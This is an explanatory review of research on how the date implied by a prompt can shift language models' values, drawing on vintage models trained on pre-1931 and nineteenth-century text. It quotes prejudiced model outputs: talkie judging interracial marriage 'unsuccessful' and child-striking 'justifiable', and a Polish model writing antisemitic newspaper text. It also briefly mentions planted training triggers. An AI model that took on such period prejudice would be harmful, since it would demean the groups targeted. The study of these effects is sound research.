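# How the implied date affects the values and behaviour of language models

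## What would it mean for a model's values to depend on the date?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text written at many different dates. A sermon from 1850 and a web forum from 2020 give different advice on how to treat a disobedient child, and one model may learn from both. Its values could therefore depend on the implied date, which is the date a prompt states or suggests through its wording, the events it mentions or the world it describes. An era effect is a systematic change in a model's expressed values or behaviour in a direction that fits the implied period. A model that approved more of caning when the prompt suggested 1850 would show an era effect, but one whose answers changed without fitting the period would not.

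Nobody has to intend an era effect for one to appear. The reason lies in how these models learn.

### Prediction, and why a date is evidence

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model is trained to predict text. It receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After this stage, the model is called a base model, and it only continues text.

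What comes next in a document depends on who is writing it, and documents seldom carry a reliable label. But a speaker's traits, values and style persist across documents, so inferring the speaker makes the text easier to predict, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out. Inferring the speaker's date helps in the same way. A letter's dateline is evidence of the date, and so is the hyphen in "to-day". For *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues trained a small model to estimate a passage's publication date from its language. Events are also evidence in principle, but *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that models are poor at identifying the year of a named event.

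A toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows a network inferring what kind of author wrote a text. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three kinds of author: some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. The encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, but the network's internal state after five tokens identified the kind of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set that state by hand to the average for the first kind of author, the network produced that author's propositions 89% of the time.

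Now replace the authors with periods. The following numbers are invented. Suppose old text endorses beating a child for lying 80% of the time, and recent text 5% of the time. Let *w* be the weight on old text, meaning the probability, given everything in the prompt so far, that the writer belongs to the old period. The model's prediction is then a weighted average:

P(endorse) = *w* × 0.80 + (1 − *w*) × 0.05

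If the prompt gives no hint of a period, *w* might be 10%, and the model endorses the beating 12.5% of the time (0.08 + 0.045). If a cue in the prompt raises *w* to 90%, the figure becomes 72.5% (0.72 + 0.005), even though the model's parameters are the same.

Under Bayes' rule, a cue multiplies the odds that a text is old by how many times more likely the cue is in old text than in recent text. Raising those odds from 1:9 to 9:1 therefore takes a cue that is 81 times more likely in old text. From the same starting odds, a turn of phrase only nine times more common in old text would bring *w* to 50% and endorsement to 42.5%. A bare mention of "1870" may be a weaker cue than it looks, because many recent history books and historical novels mention 1870 while their writers hold recent norms. It could mostly raise the weight on a modern person writing about the past.

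The weighted average is an idealisation, but it has decent support. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model learns from the examples in a prompt by inferring a hidden concept that they share. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how closely small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) match the ideal Bayesian predictor. In one test, each training sequence came from one of three families of random source, with no label to show which. The ideal predictor averages the three families' predictions, weighted by how well each family fits the sequence so far. After four tokens, the four-layer networks came within about 0.005 bits of it. However, these sequences were artificial, and the text in a web corpus doesn't come from a clearly defined set of sources.

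Some evidence suggests that full-sized models also represent something like a historical period. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the internal states of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, fall along a smooth curve that runs in order from Old English to modern English. When they pushed the states towards 1500 to 1700, the model wrote "thou" and "hath", and the sample outputs also showed an older moral and cosmological outlook.

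### What post-training can do about it

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on dialogues and reinforce the answers they prefer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that the model has already learned to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The company that deploys the assistant usually adds a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message that often includes the current date. The date is useful because the training data contain little or nothing from after a certain point, called the knowledge cutoff. A developer can also supply newer facts through search or further training. Any such update to what a model takes to be true of the present is a knowledge refresh.

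Post-training could make the date practically irrelevant to the child-beating question. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) sets out the standard mathematical treatment, in which the ideal result of reward training is the base model's probability for each answer multiplied by an exponential of that answer's reward. For a question with two answers, this multiplies the odds of endorsement by a constant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the constant is one thousandth. The 12.5% becomes 0.014% and the 72.5% becomes 0.26%, so the model practically never endorses the beating, whatever the cue. If the constant is only one tenth, the two figures are 1.4% and 21%, and the date still matters considerably. In both cases the cue multiplies the odds by about 18, as before, but strong post-training hides this by pushing both probabilities close to zero.

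This assumes that the reward applies equally with and without the cue. It might not if the developers trained only on prompts set in the present. But experiments by Dierking and colleagues suggest that a trained preference generalises beyond the training prompts. They trained three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and kept all questions about work and family out of the training. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions, including those about work and family. With more training, they chose it even when the prompt told them to answer from the opposite point of view, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed that view. Heavy-handed post-training might therefore make a model's own answer stable but weaken its ability to describe anyone else's. However, the training in these experiments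 was deliberately one-sided, while commercial post-training mixes many aims.

Other findings suggest that the Assistant's character is less firmly fixed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) calls the model's position as the Assistant "somewhat fragile", since certain prompts and even ordinary conversations can move it. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds, which then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. It's hard to predict which of these tendencies will be stronger in a given assistant.

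### Four things that look alike

Suppose a tester puts the year 1870 into a prompt and the model approves of beating a child. Four different explanations could account for that answer.

A model whose answers change with the date may only be reporting what people believed at the time. Attributed values are the values a model says a given population holds or held. *ChronoCulture* (2026), for example, compares a model's predictions for a named year with real survey answers from that year. A historian can explain that Victorian parents approved of the cane without endorsing it. To check whether a model is doing the same, one can also ask it whether those parents were right. If it is only reporting, its answer to that question should be the same as when the prompt has no date.

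Or the model may be playing a role. Underwood and colleagues ask models to answer as, for example, "an American fashion writer in the 1870s", so a period opinion is what the user asked for. A tester can check for this by removing the role and keeping the date. *ANIMASK* (2026) makes a similar comparison in simulated stories, removing a character's persona at each decision to find out what the model would do without it. Another check is to challenge the model's answers. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models assert false claims that historical figures such as Darwin would have accepted, then challenged the claims and asked further questions that depended on them. After light training on in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B stood by the claims 14% of the time and reasoned from them 35% of the time. After a deeper form of character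 training, the figures were 62% and 70%. These were factual claims, but the same two checks would work for moral ones. The results also show that roles vary in depth, and that with deep enough training a model starts to act as if it believes what its character says.

Own-voice values are the values a model expresses when it answers as itself. A shift in these is the most serious possibility and needs the most evidence. A test for it should include the date only as background, without asking the model to play a role or answer a question about history. If the model's values have shifted, its judgment should still move towards the period's norms, and the change should persist when the question is reworded and carry over into related tasks, such as drafting a school's discipline policy. Earlier dates should also have a larger effect, with 1870 moving the answer further than 1950 does.

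Finally, the change may be noise. Almost any edit to a prompt alters some answers. On tests with right answers, this can be measured as churn, the share of items that switch between correct and incorrect when only the date changes. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages, and measured where each passage meant to be neutral fell between the same model's arguments for and against. Variation among wordings of the same request made up 88% of the total variance, and setting the models' sampling randomness to zero didn't reduce that share. A single pair of prompts, one dated and one not, therefore gives almost no evidence of a date effect. A tester needs many wordings, plus control edits that carry no information about the period, such as changing 3 March to 4 March. If the change is noise, the answers should scatter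 about as much under the control edits as under a change of century, and in no consistent direction.

### When the right action changes and the values don't

A date is also a fact, and facts affect what one should do. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. Its aim of suggesting something suitable stays the same. Dates can work in the same way. Suppose a user in Britain was born in 2008 and wants help ordering wine. An assistant that respects the legal drinking age should refuse if its system prompt gives the year as 2024 and help if the prompt gives 2027.

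To separate this from a change in values, the tester can state the relevant fact in the prompt. If the prompt says that the user is 19 and the two dates now produce the same answer, the date mattered only because it implied the user's age. If the answers still differ, the date is affecting them in some other way. Moral questions are rarely this easy to test. A model that is more permissive about caning in an 1870 setting may be responding to the law of the time or to the lack of alternatives, so the tester would have to specify those as well.

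An era effect would come from ordinary text, so there would be no designer who could say what the cue is or where to look for it. A planted trigger, by contrast, is a cue that someone deliberately trained a model to respond to. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), for example, models learned from specially chosen stories to bring up crows after an unrelated prompt.

### Dependence on context that nobody planted

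Language is the closest comparison to the date, because it is also a clue to who is writing. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* describes a test of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and their smaller siblings, models from early 2026. Each model rated a set of sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society, 20 times per topic and language. With Arabic prompts, the ratings of homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion were generally lower, and those of Islam, Christianity and religion in general were higher. Ratings of gender equality, democracy and free speech stayed comparatively stable. The two larger models' ratings varied more across languages than those of the smaller ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, so these results don't suggest that the effect fades with size. The test covered only four languages,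 and translation always changes a question slightly.

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* that it is a mistake to treat a model as an individual with one set of values. They gave GPT-3.5 standard psychological questionnaires in various irrelevant contexts. Formatting the questions as C++ code instead of a chat lowered its scores for benevolence and universalism, and a conversation about jokes raised its score for indulgence compared with one about grammar. Changing the kind of music described in a Wikipedia paragraph shifted nearly all the values. Kovač and colleagues repeated every questionnaire with 50 orderings of the answers, so chance in a single run doesn't explain these shifts. But nobody would have predicted them from the contexts, so a statistically significant change after adding a date counts as an era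 effect only if its direction fits the era.

A model's answers change with the language of the prompt, but they match the values of that language's speakers only loosely. In the same ratings test, Chinese prompts produced relatively high scores for homosexuality, which doesn't obviously match opinion in China. Amayuelas and colleagues found that language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variance as the choice of model did, and that the pattern was largely shared between models from different companies. But the pattern matched known cultural differences no better than chance. If dates behave like languages, they may well change a model's answers without bringing them closer to the values of the period.

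Dates can only work this way if training text differs from one date to another, and it does. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examines three large collections of web text that developers use for pretraining, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. The mix of topics, the grammar and the average meaning of documents all drifted further from the 2013 starting point nearly every year. Separate small models were also trained on single years, and each predicted text less well the further the test year was from its training year, especially if the test year was later. Part of the drift comes from how the text was collected, as the sharpest jump is in 2017, when the web archive behind all three collections widened its coverage. AI-written text probably adds to the drift after 2022.

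These measurements concern wording and subject matter, not values, and a dozen years is a short time for values to change. Older text is also scarce in such collections. *Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model*, an essay in Inference Magazine, argues that most of a model's training text dates from the last few years and that post-training then moves the model further towards the present, but it offers no data for this. In the worked example, this would mean a small *w* followed by a heavy penalty. One way around the scarcity is to build a vintage model, which is trained only on text written before a chosen historical date, so that *w* is 100% from the start.

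## What values does a model learn from the text of one period?

A vintage model can only have learned its view of beating a child from old writing, unless later material entered during training. If such a model expresses the norms of its period in its own voice, then text from that period is enough to set a model's norms. Most of the evidence comes from one model, talkie, so its strength depends on how the developers kept later material out and where they failed.

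### A model that stops in 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States.

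A document catalogued as old may contain modern text, because the date is wrong or a modern editor added an introduction and footnotes. Levine and colleagues therefore built a classifier to detect word sequences that don't belong in the period, and removed the documents it flagged. It missed some, so an earlier and smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

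The leak looks small when measured in facts. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, asked the conversational version of talkie about 1,025 events from after 1930. Its answers showed some knowledge of 0.9% of them, and none gave both the right year and correct details. By the looser standard, its answers showed knowledge of 53% of the earlier events, so general ignorance of history doesn't explain the low figure. But leaked values are harder to find than leaked facts because, as Luo and colleagues point out, someone has to draw out specific answers and judge them. A preface from the 1960s could bring in a later attitude to women's work without mentioning any event a quiz would cover.

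Post-training is a more obvious way for modern influence to enter, because there are no chat transcripts from 1930 to train on. Levine and colleagues first made pairs of instructions and responses from old books with a regular layout, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers to a range of synthetic requests, and trained talkie on those judgments. This raised its average score for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of training used selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

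During training, Claude graded talkie on how well it followed instructions, not on its morals. Levine and colleagues accept that this makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and the smaller version started writing in listicles after the training. A grader from 2026 may also prefer answers that sound decent in 2026, even when it is only grading instruction-following. This would most likely pull talkie towards the present and hide some of its period norms.

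### Twelve moral questions

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared talkie's moral judgments with those of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026. The study used a vintage model because telling a modern one to speak from 1930 doesn't reliably keep out later knowledge.

Yakura and colleagues took their twelve questions from opinion surveys. Eight came from Gallup polls of the 1930s to the 1960s, and four from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972. They rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence with no moral vocabulary. For example, a 1969 poll asked people whether premarital sex is wrong. The new version named only the act and ended with the word "is". Each model supplied a one-word judgment and, in a second step, a reason of at most twelve words.

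The two models gave opposite answers to ten of the twelve questions. The topics included contraception, capital punishment, abortion, same-sex relations, paid work for married women and women in high office. Talkie called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It called striking a misbehaving child "justifiable", because "it prevents him from doing worse". The prompts mentioned no date and assigned no role, so these count as own-voice values. These values weren't perfectly consistent. In free conversation, people often pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups by another standard.

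Some of these answers obviously fit 1930, but the comparison with surveys was less clear. For each of the eight Gallup questions, Yakura and colleagues compared the side talkie usually took with the oldest available poll result. The two agreed on five. Coin flips would match at least five of the eight results 36% of the time. Yakura and colleagues also report the result without the abortion question, because that poll asked about specific cases. Five out of seven is not much better, since coin flips would do at least that well 23% of the time. The polls are also an imperfect measure of opinion in 1930, because Gallup started in 1935, some of the questions date from the 1960s, and opinion may have changed in between. So talkie's answers clearly differ from those of a current assistant, but there is little statistical evidence that they match public opinion in 1930.

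The study's main purpose was to measure how these conversations affected 240 participants. Those who talked with talkie lowered their rating of people's morals a century ago, and on average they no longer believed that morals had declined since then. Those who talked with GPT-5.5 barely changed their minds.

### Does the method exaggerate the contrast?

Participants had to guess each model's answers, so the study needed one fixed answer per question and model. Yakura and colleagues sampled each model 25 times per question, read the results and kept one answer that was coherent and not circular, preferring the side the model took most often. They did not edit the answers or select for any particular position.

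Keeping only each model's majority answer can still make two models look further apart than they are. Suppose that talkie condemns some practice in 15 of 25 draws and GPT-5.5 condemns it in 10 of 25. The models differ by 20 percentage points, but comparing only their majority answers would show complete disagreement. A model that gives one answer 60% of the time would also, by chance, show the opposite majority in about 15% of samples of 25.

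This probably distorted only a few questions. Yakura and colleagues marked only two of the twelve questions, on euthanasia and the physical discipline of children, as having answers on both sides, so the majority was presumably clear on the other ten. But the worked example uses the question on physical discipline, so "justifiable" is probably only one of two views in talkie's answers.

A larger concern is that in 94 of 300 draws, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a position. Yakura and colleagues then restricted it to two possible verdicts, so draws in which talkie gave an opinion and GPT-5.5 gave none were counted as agreement or disagreement.

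The choice of questions also favoured disagreement. The General Social Survey is too large to read through, so Yakura and colleagues ranked its questions by how far public opinion had moved and took the top question in each category. They describe the final twelve as a sample of contested positions, not as representative of moral topics in general. The result of ten out of twelve therefore doesn't estimate the share of all moral questions on which 1930 and 2026 differ.

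The date of the training text may not be the only cause of the contrast, because talkie and GPT-5.5 also differ in size, style, capability and willingness to answer. OpenAI also post-trained GPT-5.5, so part of the contrast may reflect what OpenAI chose to reinforce rather than what people write on the web today. It is unclear how much post-training talkie had, because Yakura and colleagues describe the deployed version as instruction-tuned in one place and as having no instruction tuning in another. If they used the base model for the twelve questions, Claude had no influence on its answers.

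A better comparison is already possible, because Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on recent web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The release page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, lists the twin as a base model. Someone could give both base models the twelve sentences several hundred times and report how often each model's answers favour each side. This would remove the differences in size and post-training, without having to pick a single answer from each model.

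The twin would still differ from talkie in more than date, because web pages are a different kind of writing from newspapers and patents. Old text is also full of scanning errors. In tests by Levine and colleagues, models trained on raw machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Yakura and colleagues suggest a series of models with cutoffs staggered from 1900 to 2000, which would come closer to changing only the date. Luo and colleagues mention a shorter series that already exists, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

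A vintage model may also misunderstand a modern question, and then its answer isn't evidence of a moral difference. Talkie first took a sentence about a woman ending a pregnancy to be about childbirth, so Yakura and colleagues had to add the word "deliberately". Unfamiliar style can also affect a model's answers, though apparently talkie's less than other models'. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of common-sense questions in the prose of around 1800, their own 1913 model's score rose from 36% to 40%, and the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Talkie's score hardly changed.

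### Other periods and languages

Luo and colleagues trained their 1913 model, TypewriterLM, from scratch on English text. Kocur (2026, *Wieszcz-XIX*) trained three much smaller models from scratch on Polish text, and Liu (2026, *Lüshi-1840*) did the same with a Classical Chinese model.

| Model | Intended period | Parameters | Main source of text | Examples of later material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
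| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 billion | English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | the New Deal, the United Nations |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | Harvard library books (98%) | the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | 1800–1918 | 349 million | Polish periodicals, mostly from one digitising institution | translations of Proust from the late 1930s |
| Lüshi-1840 | before 1840 | 983 million | two open collections of Classical Chinese | notes by a medical editor of 1924 |

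The Polish models provide the most direct evidence on attitudes. Kocur prompted two of them with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", and both continued it as a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model produced a stock character of the antisemitic press, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a demographic analysis, with invented and contradictory population figures. When the opening was neutral ("We are informed from Warsaw that"), the larger model wrote a birth notice.

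One prompt of each kind is weak evidence, so Kocur also ran 2,577 neutral openings, taken from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group. The larger model's continuations named such a group 12.4% of the time. Kocur read 32 of these 320 continuations and judged three prejudiced. These figures suggest that a little over 1% of neutral openings lead to prejudiced text, but with only three cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 3%. Automated judging didn't help, because when five modern language models applied the same written criterion to an earlier version of the set, the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest.

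Neutral prompts show how often prejudice appears when the prompt doesn't raise the topic, while prompts that name a topic show what the model tends to write once it has come up. The twelve questions that Yakura and colleagues used all name their topic, so they don't measure how often talkie would express such opinions without being asked. The Polish results also show that a corpus from one period doesn't produce one constant attitude. The prompt still determines what kind of old text the model continues, and the same newspaper could contain both a birth notice and a hostile column.

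TypewriterLM's post-training was stricter than talkie's. Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if its words appeared in a particular passage from before 1913, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Claude Opus wrote questions to go with the first thousand answers. TypewriterLM then learned to write questions, and the team used it to produce nearly 288,000 more question-answer pairs. A modern model judged which of those to keep, so some present-day preference could have affected the selection, but it couldn't put its own words into an answer. The method shows that a vintage model can learn to converse without copying a modern assistant's answers. Luo and colleagues mainly tested TypewriterLM's general ability and its knowledge of events, so how its moral judgments compare with talkie's is an open question.

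### Whose norms, and from which years?

A model trained on old text learns from an imperfect record of what people believed at the time. Most people in 1900 published nothing. Yakura and colleagues note that surviving text over-represents the literate and the well connected, and that each later step, from archiving to scanning, can add to the bias. Underwood and colleagues add that even a perfect model of the texts might not be a model of the writers' minds, because people don't print everything they believe and sometimes print things they don't believe.

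Some of the corpora in the table come from a narrow selection of sources. Nearly all of TypewriterLM's text comes from the collections of one American university library. Four-fifths of the Polish text comes from one digitising institution, and the best collection of the Polish press is missing because its server required a login when Kocur gathered the data. If the output of a model trained on either corpus favours the cane, that is evidence of what those collections contain, but working-class mothers might have thought quite differently.

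A date in a model's name, such as "1930", is best read as an upper limit on the dates of its training text. A corpus that ends in 1913 also contains all the earlier text its builders could find, and TypewriterLM's text is concentrated between 1800 and 1900. Its norms are therefore likely to be some average over the nineteenth century, with little contribution from 1913. Underwood and colleagues warn that a model trained on the past may still be poor at producing text that fits any specific point in it.

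Liu's work shows that a corpus labelled with one period can contain text from another. Chinese collections seldom give dates, so Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method confused the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, with the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. The resulting corpus mostly stopped in 1644, almost two centuries too early, but still contained twentieth-century writing. For the second attempt, Liu had a modern language model classify the books from their titles, categories and opening characters, and then removed passages with later names and dates.

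To test the result, Liu measured how well Lüshi-1840 could predict historical annals, year by year, compared with a modern model. Its error relative to the modern model was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. But the error had begun to rise by the 1820s, and Liu puts the real boundary nearer to 1820 than to 1840. The official chronicles that make up much of the later training text end in 1820, and the next set wasn't compiled until 1856. The test measures knowledge rather than norms, but norms learned from the same chronicles would presumably have the same boundary.

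Dating mistakes can also let in text that is much too recent. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the Civil Rights Act to a journal that began before 1913 and was still appearing decades later. The library catalogue had dated every volume to the year of the first. Kocur found a similar problem with translations, which the catalogue had dated to the period of the original work. The amounts are small, with the affected source making up at most 0.38% of the Polish corpus. They probably can't explain a model's main attitudes, but they could matter for a topic that rarely comes up in the old text.

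### An earlier attempt with modern models

An earlier approach took less computing than training these models. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 3, an open model that Meta had trained on modern text, and trained separate copies further on the writing of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They used two model sizes for each century, which gave 18 models. They wanted to help AI systems learn how moral views have changed, so that such systems wouldn't make present views permanent.

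The texts themselves changed in ways a historian would expect. Qiu and colleagues converted sentences into numerical representations of their meaning and tracked five value-related themes over time. The religion theme peaked in the sixteenth century, during the Reformation, and dropped sharply after the seventeenth.

The models followed the history less well. Qiu and colleagues tested them with 5,104 questions on 19 dimensions of morality and worldview, and concluded that they had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. One likely reason is that the models had learned modern norms first, and the later training never removed them. In the worked example, this would be like raising the weight on old text without bringing it near 100%. The training that taught the models to answer questions may also have reduced the differences between them, because Qiu and colleagues used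 the same conversations for every century's model and chose them with GPT-4 to be timeless and neutral in values. ProgressGym includes no models trained on old text from the start, so it can't separate these explanations.

### From one period to all periods

Talkie and the Polish models are strong evidence that a model can learn norms from its training text. Talkie's view of interracial marriage most plausibly came from the text it learned from. Nobody chose that view, its developers would presumably have preferred a different one, and modern post-training, if it had any effect on the view, should have weakened it.

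But a vintage model is trained on only one period, so it can't show what a model trained on all periods would do. With the invented figures from the worked example, a vintage model would endorse beating a child for lying 80% of the time, and a model trained only on recent text would endorse it 5% of the time. Those two results can't show how a third model, trained on one part old text and nine parts recent text, would behave. It might blend the values of the two periods and endorse the beating 12.5% of the time, whatever date the prompt implies, or it might keep them apart and endorse it 72.5% of the time when a strong cue suggests the past.

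The third model can switch only if it has learned which norms go with which period and the prompt contains a cue that it uses. If it is an assistant, the ability to switch must also survive post-training. None of these conditions applies to a vintage model.

Kocur ran a small experiment on the second step, using spelling instead of values. Many Polish words had two accepted spellings before 1918, and only one of them survived. The largest vintage model used the surviving form 27% of the time, close to the 33% in comparable text from its corpus. Two modern Polish base models used it 96% and 99% of the time. Adding a line above the modern models' prompts that announced an excerpt from a 1905 newspaper in the old spelling made almost no difference (97% and 98%). When Kocur instead showed them four real passages in the old spelling, the figures fell to 45% and 77%. However, a model can copy a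 spelling from the passage above without inferring anything about the year, and models trained mainly on contemporary Polish had probably seen little of the old spelling.

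## How does a model trained on all periods represent the current year?

Kocur's spelling experiment suggests that a stated date might affect only a model's answers about the date, not the habits it learned from text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, an August 2026 study by a team at Stanford University, found a similar split. The team measured the year a model treats as current in two ways, looked for both inside the model, and then tried to change them.

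### Two ways to measure the year

English speakers write "In 1960 there were" but "In 2060 there will be", so a model that predicts verbs well has to treat some year as the border between past and future. The Stanford team gave models the opening "In [year] there" for the years 1950 to 2050 and recorded the probabilities of five possible next words. They counted "was" and "were" as past, and grouped "is", "are" and "will" as present or future because English often uses the present tense for planned events. The associative current year, or tense year for short, is the first year for which the present or future group is more probable than the past group.

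The numbers in this example are invented. After "In 2021 there", a model gives the past words a probability of 60% and the others 33%. The probabilities are 49% and 44% after "In 2022 there", and 31% and 62% after "In 2023 there". The model's tense year is 2023, the first of these years in which the others are more likely than the past words.

The team measured a model's declarative current year, or stated year, by asking the model directly. They used ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is" for base models and "As of today, what is the year?" for assistants, then averaged the model's most probable answers to each. If a model answers 2008 three times, 2015 four times and 2021 three times, the average is 2014.7 and its stated year is 2015. Because an average can hide the fact that a model has no settled answer, the team also reported how much the ten answers varied.

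The tense result doesn't depend much on the exact wording. Six other openings, including "In the magic show in [year], there magically", produced a similar change from past to present tense. For sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The party was fun in [year]", the probability rose as the year approached the end of the training data and then dropped sharply, in both tenses.

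### Where the two years come from

The tense year is a good estimate of when a model's pretraining data end. Across 13 base models, it differed from the cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for an older method that finds the date of the Wikipedia text a model predicts best. The tense year matched the cutoff year for four models, was one or two years early for eight, and was a year late for one. The early estimates may occur because people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the pretraining data contain relatively little text about the last months before the cutoff.

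The clearest evidence that pretraining text sets the tense year comes from OLMo2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. OLMo2's pretraining has two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on a smaller, selected mix. Between the first stage and the second, the tense year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The Stanford team then calculated a tense year from samples of the data alone, by counting how often each verb followed the exact phrase "In [year] there". This gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. Counting years and verbs that appeared anywhere in the same sentence gave 2017 and 2023. Simple word counts therefore roughly predict the tense year. The models' tense year moved when the text changed, hardly moved within each stage,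 and persisted through post-training.

The stated year, by contrast, settled during supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations. After pretraining, the smaller OLMo2 model gave an average year of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts, and assigned its own answers a probability of only about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning, all ten prompts produced 2023, with an average probability of 60%. Later steps of post-training changed little.

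Supervised fine-tuning could have had this effect by teaching the model to answer questions or by showing it recent years. To separate these explanations, the team repeated the training without any example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model gave 2021 on every prompt that produced a year. Learning to answer questions was therefore enough to make the answers agree, but not to bring them to 2023. The team also trained eight models on data with every year shifted by a fixed amount, such as 200 years forward or 35 back. The year each model stated shifted by almost the same amount, to 2223 and 1988 in these two cases.

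### Looking for the year inside the model

For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A direction is a weighted combination of these numbers. The Stanford team searched the larger OLMo2 model for a single direction that encodes whether a year is in the past or the future.

They exchanged that information between two prompts. With "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there", for example, they would run the model on both and replace the part of the first run's activations along the chosen direction with the corresponding part from the second. If the direction carries the relevant information, the model should then predict "will" instead of "were", even though the prompt still contains 1960. The team used years from 1000 to 4000, trained the direction on about 20,000 such pairs, and tested it on other pairs.

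They found a direction that worked at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22 of the model's 32. Several controls suggest that this wasn't an artefact of the method. In 86% of the test pairs the two years called for different tenses, and a random direction gave the right tense only in the other 14%, where nothing needed to change. The method failed completely on a network with random weights. Swapping in activations from phrases such as "In Amsterdam there" mostly failed as well. However, swapping in activations from a number in a sum, such as the 1789 in "732 - 1 + 1789 is", worked over 90% of the time in some early layers. Those layers apparently treat anything that looks like a year as a year, and only the later layers use the context.

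The team used a cruder technique for the stated year. They set the output of one type of component to zero across five neighbouring layers, one token at a time, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for a year prefix such as "202". They compared four wordings: "What is the current year?", "Current year:", "What is the date today?" and "Date today:". The important tokens and layers differed between wordings. Often the most important token was the first one in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time. The team concluded that the stated year has no consistent pathway and does not share the mechanism behind the tense year.

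That conclusion is plausible, but the two tasks are different enough that some difference in mechanism would follow anyway. The tense prompt supplies a year that the model only has to place before or after the present, while the question about the date requires the model to produce a year. The team also didn't search for a single direction behind the stated year, so one could exist that switching components off didn't reveal. The team's attempts to move the two years are better evidence that they are separate.

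### Trying to move the year

*Dating the Model* (2026) points out that some chat software inserts the date above the system prompt without showing it to the user or researcher. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that this inserted date can change a model's accuracy. The Stanford team put "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt and tried every year from 1900 to 2250.

One version of the smaller OLMo2 model was trained with such a sentence in its system prompt. Its stated year matched the target exactly in 94.6% of cases, but its tense year matched in only 1.7% (six of 351). Even those six matches were probably coincidences, because the tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the prompt, and a few targets were bound to coincide with it. Without this training, the stated year matched in 50.7% of cases and the tense year in 1.4%.

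Newer and larger models gave more mixed results:

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Tense year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
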